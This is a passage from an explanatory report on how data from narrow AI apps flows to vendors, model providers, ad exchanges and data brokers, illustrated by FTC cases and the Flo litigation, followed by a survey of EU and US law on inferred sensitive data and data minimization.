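A vendor can promise to compute only what its product's function requires, but it still receives the user's input. The case for narrow tools therefore also assumes that a single-purpose product keeps and shares little of what it receives. It further assumes that data from separate products can't be combined, so that someone who uses ten of them leaves ten partial records instead of one full profile. Whether these assumptions hold depends much more on the companies involved than on what the product does.

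### The route of a request

Suppose the owner of the yellowing houseplant uses a free plant identifier that shows ads and runs on another company's model. Data from one request can end up in five places.

1. The vendor's storage receives the photo, the IP address and any account number.
2. The model provider receives the photo and the prompt. They usually come from the vendor's server, so they need not include anything that identifies the user's phone.
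3. An analytics company receives a record of what the user tapped, with identifiers for the phone, through code that the vendor has built into the app. Developers call such ready-made code a software development kit, or SDK.
4. An advertising exchange receives a description of the user and the phone, and auctions the space for an ad.
5. A data broker collects such descriptions from many apps and sells them.

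The photo normally goes no further than the model provider. The exchange and the broker get much less detailed data, but they get it from many apps.

Much of the public evidence about exchanges and brokers comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, an FTC complaint against a data broker, describes the message an exchange sends to possible advertisers, which includes the phone's advertising identifier, the time, the app's name, the phone's manufacturer and, if location sharing is on, precise coordinates. FTC staff explain that each auction can send this information to dozens of bidders, and that few if any technical controls stop the losing bidders from keeping it.

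Mobilewalla allegedly kept data from ad auctions, against the exchanges' rules. The company estimated that about 60 percent of its data from January 2018 to June 2020 came from these auctions. In that period it collected more than two billion advertising identifiers, many without a location.

### How one identifier joins several tools

A phone's operating system assigns an advertising identifier, and different apps on the phone can pass on the same identifier. A broker can therefore use it to join the apps' records without any of the AI methods described earlier. In this invented example, three apps on one phone each supply one record.

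| App | Advertising identifier | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plant identifier | 7f3a… | Coordinates of a garden, Sunday morning |
| Running diary | 7f3a… | Coordinates of a clinic, Tuesday at 9:00 |
| Pregnancy tracker | 7f3a… | The name of the app |

Each app sent little, but together the records suggest where a pregnant woman lives and gets medical care. The broker may also be able to name her. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla inferred people's home addresses from where their phones were in the evening, and that it bought phone numbers already matched to advertising identifiers. In one case, a client supplied the identifiers of certain devices and received thousands of coordinates and the names of the apps they came from. One of the apps was Grindr, a gay dating app, so its name alone suggests a user's sexual orientation.

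People can switch off ad tracking on their phones, and Radway and colleagues note that phone makers have begun to restrict access to advertising identifiers. But an email address can serve the same purpose. Mobilewalla also bought hashed email addresses, which are scrambled into strings of letters and numbers. Hashing hides the address from a casual reader, but the same method always turns the same address into the same string, so two companies can match a customer who signed up to both with that address.

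### Stored photos that trained a face recognizer

A company can also put data to a new use without sharing it. Everalbum offered Ever, an app for storing and organizing photos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum then took millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public collections to develop its face recognition technology. It used the technology in the app and in services it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

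People who uploaded family photos to Everalbum for storage unknowingly helped to build a commercial face recognition product, although the company did not give its business customers any users' photos or personal information. Under a settlement the FTC later finalized, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the models it had developed with users' uploads, and the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to their use.

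### Cycle data sent to Facebook

Flo has a narrow function, tracking periods and ovulation, and that function makes its data sensitive. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains how users' answers reached Meta, Facebook's owner, between 2016 and 2019.

New Flo users had to complete a short survey. When a user tapped "Next", Flo's code labelled the question and answer and passed both to a Facebook SDK, which sent them to Meta. The label for one answer to the first question was "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT". For questions about the user's periods, Meta learned whether she had known the answer, but not the dates or lengths. It did receive her age and Flo's calculation of where she was in her cycle, such as day 16, after the fertile window. The SDK added device and advertising identifiers, which let Meta match the data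 to a Facebook profile.

Flo chose which events to record and what to call them. If it had used neutral codes, Meta would have learned much less, though it could still have known the person used a period tracker.

Users sued in 2021. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and the analytics company Flurry $3.5 million, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Flo Health; Google; Flurry to Pay $59.5M to Settle Privacy Lawsuit*. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said on October 29, 2026, that he would give these settlements final approval.

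Meta went to trial instead. In August 2025 a jury found that it had violated a California law against recording confidential communications without consent, and the judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Meta intends to appeal. The plaintiffs estimate that the case against Meta could include 1.6 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). The law provides for $5,000 per violation, according to Levine's *$59.5M Flo Health App Privacy Settlement for Past Users in the U.S* (2025), so one violation per person would total $8 billion. The court had not set the damages when Levine updated that page in February 2026.

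### Location data from ordinary apps

Flo installed the code that sent its users' data to Meta. But the developers whose apps appeared in the files of Gravy Analytics, an American location data broker, may not have known that the company had any of their users' data.

Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones and other mobile devices. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of selling lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or places of worship. The agency also alleged that Gravy kept using location data after learning that people had not given informed consent. The next month, the FTC (2025) finalized a settlement that banned nearly all use of sensitive location data. The proposed terms also required Gravy to delete its old location records or remove what made them identifying or sensitive.

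That same January, hackers published files they had stolen from the company. Biometric Update's *Breach exposes privacy risk from de-anonymization of location data* reports that they used a "misappropriated key" to enter its cloud storage. 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal* describes a list in the files naming thousands of apps as sources, including games, prayer apps and the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. An analyst who reviewed some of the data concluded that Gravy appeared to be getting the data from advertising auctions.

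In *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*, Sherman (2025) was most concerned about the pregnancy and period trackers on the list. The fact that someone uses such an app is private medical information, and someone who stops after two months may have ended a pregnancy. Sherman checked the Google Play pages of two of these apps, and neither mentioned location data.

An app's presence on the list doesn't prove its developer sold data. Tinder denied any relationship with Gravy, and Muslim Pro, a prayer app, said it showed ads but did not authorize the ad networks to collect its users' locations. Gravy's parent company says it does not use data from advertising auctions. Sherman doubts this, partly because the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Mobilewalla was supplying Gravy with such data. If the auctions were the source, a developer could have leaked its users'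 locations just by showing ads.

### A leak and a bankruptcy

The Chat & Ask AI leak exposed stored messages through a misconfiguration and did not involve advertising. A wrapper needs a message only until the model has replied, although many users want to reread old chats. It could store those chats on the phone, as Plant ID does with its users' plant libraries, but users without a backup would lose their chats if they lost the phone.

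Stored data may also outlast the company that collected it. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company stated that user data would move to the buyer with the service, except for under-18 users' accounts and data.

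A companion chatbot collects more intimate material than most narrow tools. But many narrow tools come from small companies, which may also fail or be sold, and users can't know when they sign up who will own their records in five years.

### What labels and policies disclose

Users who want to know where an app sends their data can read its app-store privacy label or its privacy policy. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 6,051 Android apps. Google's label covers 14 categories of data, such as location, photos and health, and lists separately what an app collects and what it shares. The label and the policy differed on about 33 percent of disclosures about collection and 31 percent of those about sharing. Most often, the label left out something the policy mentioned, so people who read only the label tend to get a more favorable picture of the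 app.

Errors in reading the policies could account for much of the study's finding that more than 90 percent of the apps had at least one mismatch. A language model read the policies, and in a check on 100 apps its precision and recall were between 90 and 93 percent. Suppose a policy says that an app collects seven kinds of data and shares the same seven, and the label matches it perfectly. If the model made independent errors at those rates, it would still find a false mismatch in about nine out of ten such apps. The 33 and 31 percent figures are more informative, because errors at those rates would explain only part of them.

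When a policy said only something vague like "we may share your information", the researchers assumed that the company shared everything it collected, so they may have overstated how much sharing the labels omit.

Khatun and colleagues suspect that some of the gap comes from service providers, companies that process data on the developer's behalf. Developers may mention these companies in their policies but not on their labels. They could leave the model provider behind a wrapper off a label for the same reason.

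An app's privacy label and privacy policy may agree and still be wrong, since developers write both. The study did not examine what data the apps sent. Flo, for example, had told its users that it would keep their health information confidential. Companies that buy the data may not check apps' disclosures closely. The FTC alleged that some of Mobilewalla's suppliers collected data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically reviewed the disclosures of only three to five of them, and only once.

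### The case for splitting activity

Even so, using several vendors protects people when they are really unconnected. In the earlier example of a rare illness, each of three companies with one warning sign would put the chance of illness at 7.5 percent, while one company with all three signs would put it at 84 percent. A calorie counter without access to its user's letters can't combine them with the meals, however good its model is.

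On the other hand, a large company can afford security staff and regular testing, while a small one may rely on a rented database that nobody has configured properly. The leaks described here fit that pattern, but a few cases can't show how much safer large companies are. A large company is also a more attractive target, because a thief who gets in may find all its data in one place.

### Ten tools compared with one assistant

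A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose someone produces ten kinds of records, such as meals, runs, plant photos and letters. The person either gives all ten to one general assistant or gives each to a separate tool, and has done so for five years. If each company has a probability p of a breach in the coming year, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten tools leaks is

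1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The table assumes a 2 percent yearly risk of a leak for each small company and either 2 or 0.5 percent for the assistant. These percentages are invented for illustration. The average loss is measured in months of records, so a leak of one tool's full five-year history counts as 60 months.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk per company | Records kept for | Chance of any leak | Average loss in months | Chance that two or more kinds leak |
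|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 2% | 5 years | 2% | 12 | 2% |
| One assistant | 0.5% | 5 years | 0.5% | 3 | 0.5% |
| One assistant | 0.5% | 1 month | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Ten tools | 2% | 5 years | 18% | 12 | 1.6% |
| Ten tools | 2% | 1 month | 18% | 0.2 | 1.6% |

If each of the ten tools is as secure as the assistant, together they lose as much data on average as it does. Someone who uses the tools is about nine times as likely to suffer a leak, but it will usually involve only one kind of record. Any breach of the assistant may expose all ten kinds, which almost never happens with the separate tools. If the assistant is four times as secure as each tool, it loses less data on average and is also less likely to leak two or more kinds at once.

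In this example, retention matters more than security. Keeping records for one month instead of five years cuts the average loss by a factor of 60, so ten insecure tools that delete promptly lose far less than one secure assistant that keeps everything.

The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, which favors the ten tools. If several vendors use the same database service and misconfigure it in the same way, their tools may all leak at once. Several tools may also be wrappers for the same model. The model's provider would then receive records from all of them, though under the vendors' accounts and perhaps with nothing to show that the records concern the same person.

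Data from separate tools is easier to combine when it shares an identifier. Someone who obtained two leaked files could easily join them if both contained the user's email address. If the user had given each tool a different address and the files shared no advertising identifier, that person would have to use harder methods, such as matching the starting point of a run to a garden in a photo.

Even without a breach, if six of the ten tools show ads and pass on the same advertising identifier, a broker may be able to link all six to the same person. It would learn the names of the apps, when the person used them and possibly where, but not what the letters said or what the photos showed. One assistant without ads could expose less of this information than ten free tools would.

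Users can partly control the identifiers by switching off ad tracking, paying for a version without ads or signing up with separate email addresses. They usually can't check how long a vendor keeps their data or how well the vendor protects it.

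## When the law treats an inference as sensitive data

Users who can't check what a vendor does with their data have to rely on the law. In the European Union, data can receive extra protection because someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it, even if nobody has. In Washington and California, rules on inferences mostly apply only once a company has made the inference.

### Personal data and special categories

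The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable without being named, for example through an account number, location data or an online identifier. Under the regulation's preamble, a person is identifiable if anyone has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

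What counts as anonymous therefore changes as identification gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues identified Hacker News users cheaply, which makes it harder to argue that a long comment history without a name is anonymous. Matches in Google's protected search data were far more expensive, which supports treating that data as anonymous.

The special categories of personal data in Article 9 include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. For ordinary personal data, it can often rely on its own "legitimate interests", so a vendor has good reason to argue that its data is ordinary.

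### A partner's name and a pharmacy order

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call OT, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided whether Article 9 covers facts that a reader has to deduce. Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the declarations appeared online. The applicant, OT, was sanctioned for not filing one, as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains.

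The law firm Wiggin summarizes much of the Court's reasoning, which has five steps.

1. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself.
2. A reader who sees it next to OT's name can deduce something about both people's sex life or sexual orientation.
3. Article 9 covers data "revealing" sensitive facts, and that word also fits a fact that emerges only through comparison or deduction.
4. The GDPR aims at a high level of protection, which a narrower reading would weaken.
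5. Publishing the name therefore counts as processing special-category data.

The Court applied the same reasoning to health in Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), decided in October 2024. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for not obtaining customers' explicit consent to process health data. The medicines didn't require a prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for a child or for a future headache. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought any conclusion about the customer's health was too hypothetical to count as health data.

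The judges disagreed. They held that an order is health data because it connects a medicine with known uses to a person with a name and address, even if the medicine was only probably for the customer.

In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court had also held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A false inference about someone's health can therefore fall under Article 9.

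The Court has not specified how probable an inference must be to count as sensitive data. This is a serious gap because almost any data changes the probability of something sensitive. Liking "Curly Fries" on Facebook changes the odds of many traits a little, and a rule that covered every such change would cover nearly all personal data. In OT and Lindenapotheke, an ordinary reader could easily see the connection, so neither case shows how the Court would treat a weak statistical link that only a model could find.

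Companies can't necessarily avoid Article 9 by deleting the obviously sensitive fields. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, companies must also check whether an application uses proxies for sensitive data, and such inferences may be particularly hard to eliminate from machine learning.

Some companies have already been penalised over inferences. noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), an analysis by an Austrian campaign group, describes how Austria's postal service used location and other data to estimate which party people might vote for, then sold their addresses for political advertising. The postal service received a €16 million penalty. In Norway, the courts rejected the dating app Grindr's argument that using it revealed nothing sensitive because women and straight people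 could also download it. In October 2026 the news site netzpolitik.org reported, on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, that the advertising company Xandr faced the largest data protection fine in Norway's history for passing Grindr users' data to other advertising companies.

### When data is personal for only one holder

Special-category data must be personal data, and the same file can be personal data for one company but not for another. The main authority on this is EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), which the CJEU decided on September 4, 2025.

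The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte under code numbers and kept the information that linked the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people Deloitte might receive their data.

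The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who holds it. If Deloitte could not realistically find out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB knew who the writers were when it collected the comments, and its duty to inform them depended on its own knowledge, not Deloitte's.

The facts were unusual because, as noyb notes, the codes belonged to comments rather than people, and the SRB had merged duplicate comments, so one code could stand for several writers. An advertising identifier, by contrast, follows one phone through many apps.

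The ruling suggests that a photo sent to a wrapper could be personal data for the vendor, which has the user's account, but not for a model provider that receives only the picture. However, a face or a pharmacy label in the picture could identify the user to anyone. The provider's legal role is also uncertain. After the ruling, companies and lawyers asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, whether a firm that handles data on another's behalf but can't identify anyone in it can still be a "processor" with duties under the GDPR.

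### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to change some of these rules through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The package is easy to misdescribe because a leaked draft differed from the official proposal on this subject.

The leaked draft limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. According to its explanatory text, there was no significant risk when someone could learn a person's health or sexual orientation only by comparison or deduction, or when the conclusion was uncertain. noyb pointed out that this would have reversed OT, and objected that it would have given people who announced an illness more protection than people who tried to hide it.

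The Commission dropped the change to the definition of sensitive data before it published its proposed GDPR amendments on November 19, 2025, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025) in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

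The official proposal did include an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems or their training data despite efforts to keep it out. It also added three sentences to the definition of personal data:

- Information about a person is not necessarily personal data for every company just because another company can identify the person.
- It is not personal data for a company that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
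- It does not become personal data for that company merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, argues that none of this is new, because the wording reflects the Court's decisions and a principle already in the GDPR's preamble. The regulators strongly disagreed, and their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, above all because of the last sentence. They say the SRB judgment confirms that when a company passes data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company.

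The regulators have the better argument about that sentence. Suppose a free plant-identification app has no accounts but sends each phone's advertising identifier to a broker who can name the owner. As the regulators read the judgment, the app's vendor is handling personal data. Under the Commission's wording, the vendor could argue that it can't identify anyone and that the broker's ability to do so is irrelevant. noyb and the regulators both warn that companies might split up their operations to exploit this, for example by having an outside firm handle names and payments.

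The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on October 21, 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the current definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also added a provision on pseudonymization (replacing names with codes) and safeguards for using sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

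The Council's text keeps the definition but would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues the text would presume that companies' interests outweigh users' rights almost whenever AI is involved. Rudl describes a narrower rule, under which companies would still need a legitimate interest and people could object. On either reading, the company behind a calorie counter might find it easier to train a model on the meals its users log.

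Parliament had not yet agreed on a position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and in October netzpolitik.org described Parliament's camps as far apart. Rudl reported that a common position was due in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after Parliament has a position, so the existing definitions and the Court's decisions still apply.

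### Inferred data in Washington and California

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, explicitly covers inferences. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a company derives from nonhealth data, by an algorithm or any other means, and uses to link a person with a health condition. The company generally needs the person's consent to collect more of this data than a requested service requires, and their signed authorization to sell it. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

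The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy score based on their purchases, much as Target did. The score is health data even though the purchases were ordinary. The same purchase records are not health data if the retailer doesn't use them to identify anyone's condition. This rule avoids having to decide what a shopping list might reveal, but it offers little protection if someone later steals or buys the records and draws the inference themselves.

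California's rule lets people find out what a company has inferred about them, according to a March 2022 opinion by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Consumers who ask a company for their personal information are entitled to see its inferences about them if the company drew those inferences from personal information and used them to build a profile of the person's characteristics. This holds even if the company worked from public records. A company that only works out a longer postal code to deliver a parcel has not built a profile.

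The company does not have to reveal its algorithm. Courts give weight to attorney general opinions but are not bound by them. Many small vendors may also fall outside the law, which mainly covers businesses that have more than about $27 million in yearly revenue, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their income from selling or sharing data.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one narrow area by prohibiting the inference itself. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort individual people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions, including some police work. The ban does not cover inferences about health, so it would not stop a company from looking for Parkinson's disease in voices. It also does not cover guesses about religion based on what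 someone eats, because diet is not biometric data.

### Two proposals for reform

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks that listing sensitive kinds of data has failed as an approach. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that machine learning can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data. If the law protects all data that supports such inferences, the sensitive categories cover nearly everything. If it doesn't, companies can still infer the same facts. Solove therefore wants the law to regulate data according to the harm and risk of its use, regardless of its category.

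The argument identifies a real weakness in OT, but its factual premise is too strong, since the models in the megastudy of face photos failed to predict most attributes. A list of categories is also easier to apply in advance. If an insurer raises a user's premium because of data from a calorie counter, the user may never learn the reason, and a regulator who has to prove harm may act too late. Solove accepts that judging harm and risk is difficult, but considers it unavoidable.

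In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people much less control over conclusions about them than over the data they provide. They propose regulating inferences directly, through a right that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

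This right would address false conclusions, which secrecy rules handle badly, and it would force companies to look at base rates. But "acceptable" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the test. Companies would probably resist explaining their methods, which they often regard as trade secrets. They might also collect more health data to show that their inferences are reliable. noyb already complains that regulators have little capacity or technical knowledge to assess individual companies, and this right would require many more assessments. It would also do little against a company that hides its inferences.

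### A meal photo that suggests diabetes

Suppose someone sends a calorie-counting tool a picture of grilled fish, and a blood glucose meter is visible at the edge of the table. The user has an account, so the picture is personal data for the vendor. The meter suggests that the user has diabetes, though it might belong to the user's partner.

| Rule | Vendor only estimates calories | Vendor records "probably diabetic" |
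|---|---|---|
| GDPR, special categories | Arguable | Applies, even if the guess is wrong |
| Washington's health data law | Probably doesn't cover the photo as an inference | Applies |
| California attorney general's opinion | No inference to disclose | User may see it if it is part of a profile |
| AI Act's ban on biometric sorting | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The uncertain case under the GDPR is the most common in practice. Lindenapotheke favors the user, because the picture links a medical product to an identifiable person, and the Court requires neither certainty nor an intention to learn about the user's health. But the pharmacy had to read the order to fill it, whereas a calorie counter may never detect the meter. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB considered that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special-category data. Those guidelines predate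 OT, and a court might now decide differently.

Without the meter, a single plate of fish is almost no evidence of diabetes. A year of meals with carefully recorded carbohydrates is stronger evidence, so a diary could become health data as it grows, even though no single entry would qualify. The Court has not said when that would happen, so a cautious vendor would ask for explicit consent at the start.

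Under the two reform proposals, the rules would depend more on what the vendor did with the guess. Solove would regulate using it to suggest recipes much more lightly than selling it to an insurer. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the vendor and the insurer would have to justify basing a premium on meal photos. They could hardly call the guess reliable if it were wrong as often as the flag in the earlier illness example.

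## Data minimization law and what counts as necessary

Data minimization is the rule that a company may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for some purpose. It covers a photo of grilled fish whether or not a glucose meter is visible beside the plate, so it can protect users even when it is unclear whether the photo counts as health data. The rule is hard to apply because someone has to decide which purpose to measure the data against. Companies usually write the purposes themselves, so the rule may still let them collect and keep a lot of data.

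### Purpose and necessity in the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR contains the main rules. Under purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. Under minimization, the data must be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes". The article also limits how long a company may keep data that identifies people.

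The rule against "incompatible" uses still allows some new ones. Under Article 6, companies must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and whether there are safeguards. Scientific research and statistics count as compatible if the company takes suitable precautions.

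Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". A company must build measures such as minimization into its product, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risk. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the product should process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. For a plant identifier, that could mean removing the exact coordinates from a photo before it leaves the phone, rather than relying on users to find a setting.

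All of these duties depend on how the company describes its purpose. A calorie counter could describe the purpose of collecting a meal photo in at least three ways:

- "To estimate the calories in this meal" requires one photo for a few seconds.
- "To keep your food diary" requires a record for as long as the user wants a diary, though perhaps only the name of the dish and the calories.
- "To improve our services and understand our users" could require almost anything, indefinitely.

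The last description is probably too vague to count as a "specified" purpose. But a company can also choose a specific purpose that requires exactly the data it wants. The CJEU dealt with such a purpose in a case about train tickets.

### Why a train ticket doesn't require a title

SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021, partly because addressing customers by their title was customary. On that view, collecting the title was necessary almost by definition, because the company couldn't address customers by title without it.

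In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés*, decided on January 9, 2025, the CJEU started instead from what the customer was buying, a train journey. Its reasoning about the contract had five steps.

1. A contract justifies processing data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to a purpose that is an integral part of the service. It isn't enough that the data is useful or that the contract mentions it.
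2. The railway does need to communicate with its customers, for example to send tickets and announce changes, and it may want to do so politely.
3. It can be polite without knowing a customer's gender, by using a generic greeting, as it apparently already did in some messages.
4. A customer who chose the wrong title would still get the same journey.
5. The title is therefore not necessary for the contract.

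SNCF Connect suggested another purpose at the hearing. Some night trains have carriages reserved for people of one gender, and gender may also matter when staff assist disabled passengers. The Court replied that the company could limit the question to passengers who wanted those services. This reply is especially relevant to apps, which may justify a broad permission by pointing to a feature that few people use.

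The company also relied on its "legitimate interests", the GDPR's other main legal basis for processing ordinary data without consent. The Court held that a company cannot rely on this basis if it did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it uses more data than is strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweigh the interest. Customers' first and last names seemed to be enough for personalized marketing. Customers' right to object later made no difference, because it doesn't make the data any more necessary.

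France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, then annulled the CNIL's decision and ruled that the title had to be optional, as it announced in *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*. ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets* dates the ruling to July 31.

The German lawyer Thomas Helbing concludes in *CJEU, judgment of 9 January 2025, C-394/23, Mousse* that companies may process even apparently harmless data only if it is objectively indispensable for the specific purpose. That is slightly too strong, since SNCF Connect, the company in the case, may still ask customers for their title if they are free not to answer. But the company did not win by arguing that a title is trivial, and a vendor that collects harmless-looking data could not rely on that argument either.

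### Advertising as a purpose

Free apps often have a commercial reason to collect more data than they need to function, because they earn money from advertising. Two cases against Meta limit how far advertising revenue can justify that collection.

Meta v Bundeskartellamt, decided on July 4, 2023, concerned Meta's practice of linking users' Facebook accounts to data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The ruling, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, applies the same test of necessity for a contract that the Court later used for train tickets. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find when examining an*, the Court doubted that personalized content met this test. It also held that Meta could not rely on its interest in personalized advertising without users' consent, even though that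 advertising paid for the service. A free calorie counter would therefore struggle to argue that tracking its users is necessary because it keeps the app in business.

A company can still ask for consent to use data for advertising, but almost any fact about a person might help to choose an ad, so this purpose sets no obvious limit on how much data the company can justify using. In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd*, decided on October 4, 2024, the CJEU held that minimization bars a company from targeting ads with all the personal data it has obtained, "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type". 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains that such indiscriminate use disproportionately interferes with users' rights, however sensitive or ordinary the data is.

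The operative part of the ruling doesn't set a maximum period or list the types of data a company may use. Companies know that they can't use all data indefinitely, but not whether using two years of meal records would be acceptable. The limit is still important because it doesn't depend on how a company describes its own purpose.

### Disclosed purposes and requested products

Most US states with general privacy laws limit the data a company can collect based on the purposes it has disclosed. Colorado's law, for example, requires collection to be "limited to what is reasonably necessary in relation to the specified purposes". Byte Back (2024), a privacy law blog, points out that these are the purposes stated in the company's privacy notice. A company can therefore often justify collecting more by writing a broader notice.

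The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) instead requires collection to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain the particular product the consumer asked for. Adding "market research" to the privacy notice doesn't change what the consumer requested. The act took effect on October 1, 2025, but doesn't apply to processing before April 1, 2026, according to the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024) from CCIA, a technology industry association.

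Maryland has a stricter test for sensitive data. A company may collect, process or share it only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for the product the person requested, and may not sell it. TrueVault's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* contrasts this with the usual state rule, which lets a company process sensitive data once the person consents. An earlier draft of Maryland's bill required both consent and strict necessity, but legislators removed the consent requirement.

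The act's definition of sensitive data includes a location accurate to within 1,750 feet, or about 530 metres. The exact coordinates in a phone photo would usually meet that definition. The definition also includes personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health status, so an ordinary photo can become health data if a company uses it for that purpose.

Byte Back identifies two ways around these rules. The test for ordinary data covers only collection. Once a company has the data, it may use it for other purposes compatible with those it disclosed. A shop that collects an email address to send a receipt could presumably also use it to send marketing, if it had disclosed this in advance.

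The other way is to redefine the product. Fingerprints are arguably not strictly necessary for logging in to an account, because a password also works, but they are necessary if the product is "fingerprint login". Maryland's design shifts the argument from how a company describes its purpose to how it describes its product. This is still better for users, because a company would find it harder to show that someone had requested "lifestyle analysis" than to mention it in a notice.

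The act covers companies that handled the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in the previous year, not counting data used only for payments. It also covers companies that handled the data of at least 10,000 consumers and earned more than 20 percent of their revenue from selling data. A popular calorie counter would probably meet the first threshold, but a small foraging app might meet neither. Only the state can enforce the act, and until April 2027 it may give a company 60 days to correct a violation.

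### California's enforcement and deletion orders

California's rule, in force since 2023, falls between the two designs. A company's collection, use, retention and sharing of data must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, these purposes must also match what consumers would reasonably expect, so mentioning a purpose deep in a privacy notice may not be enough.

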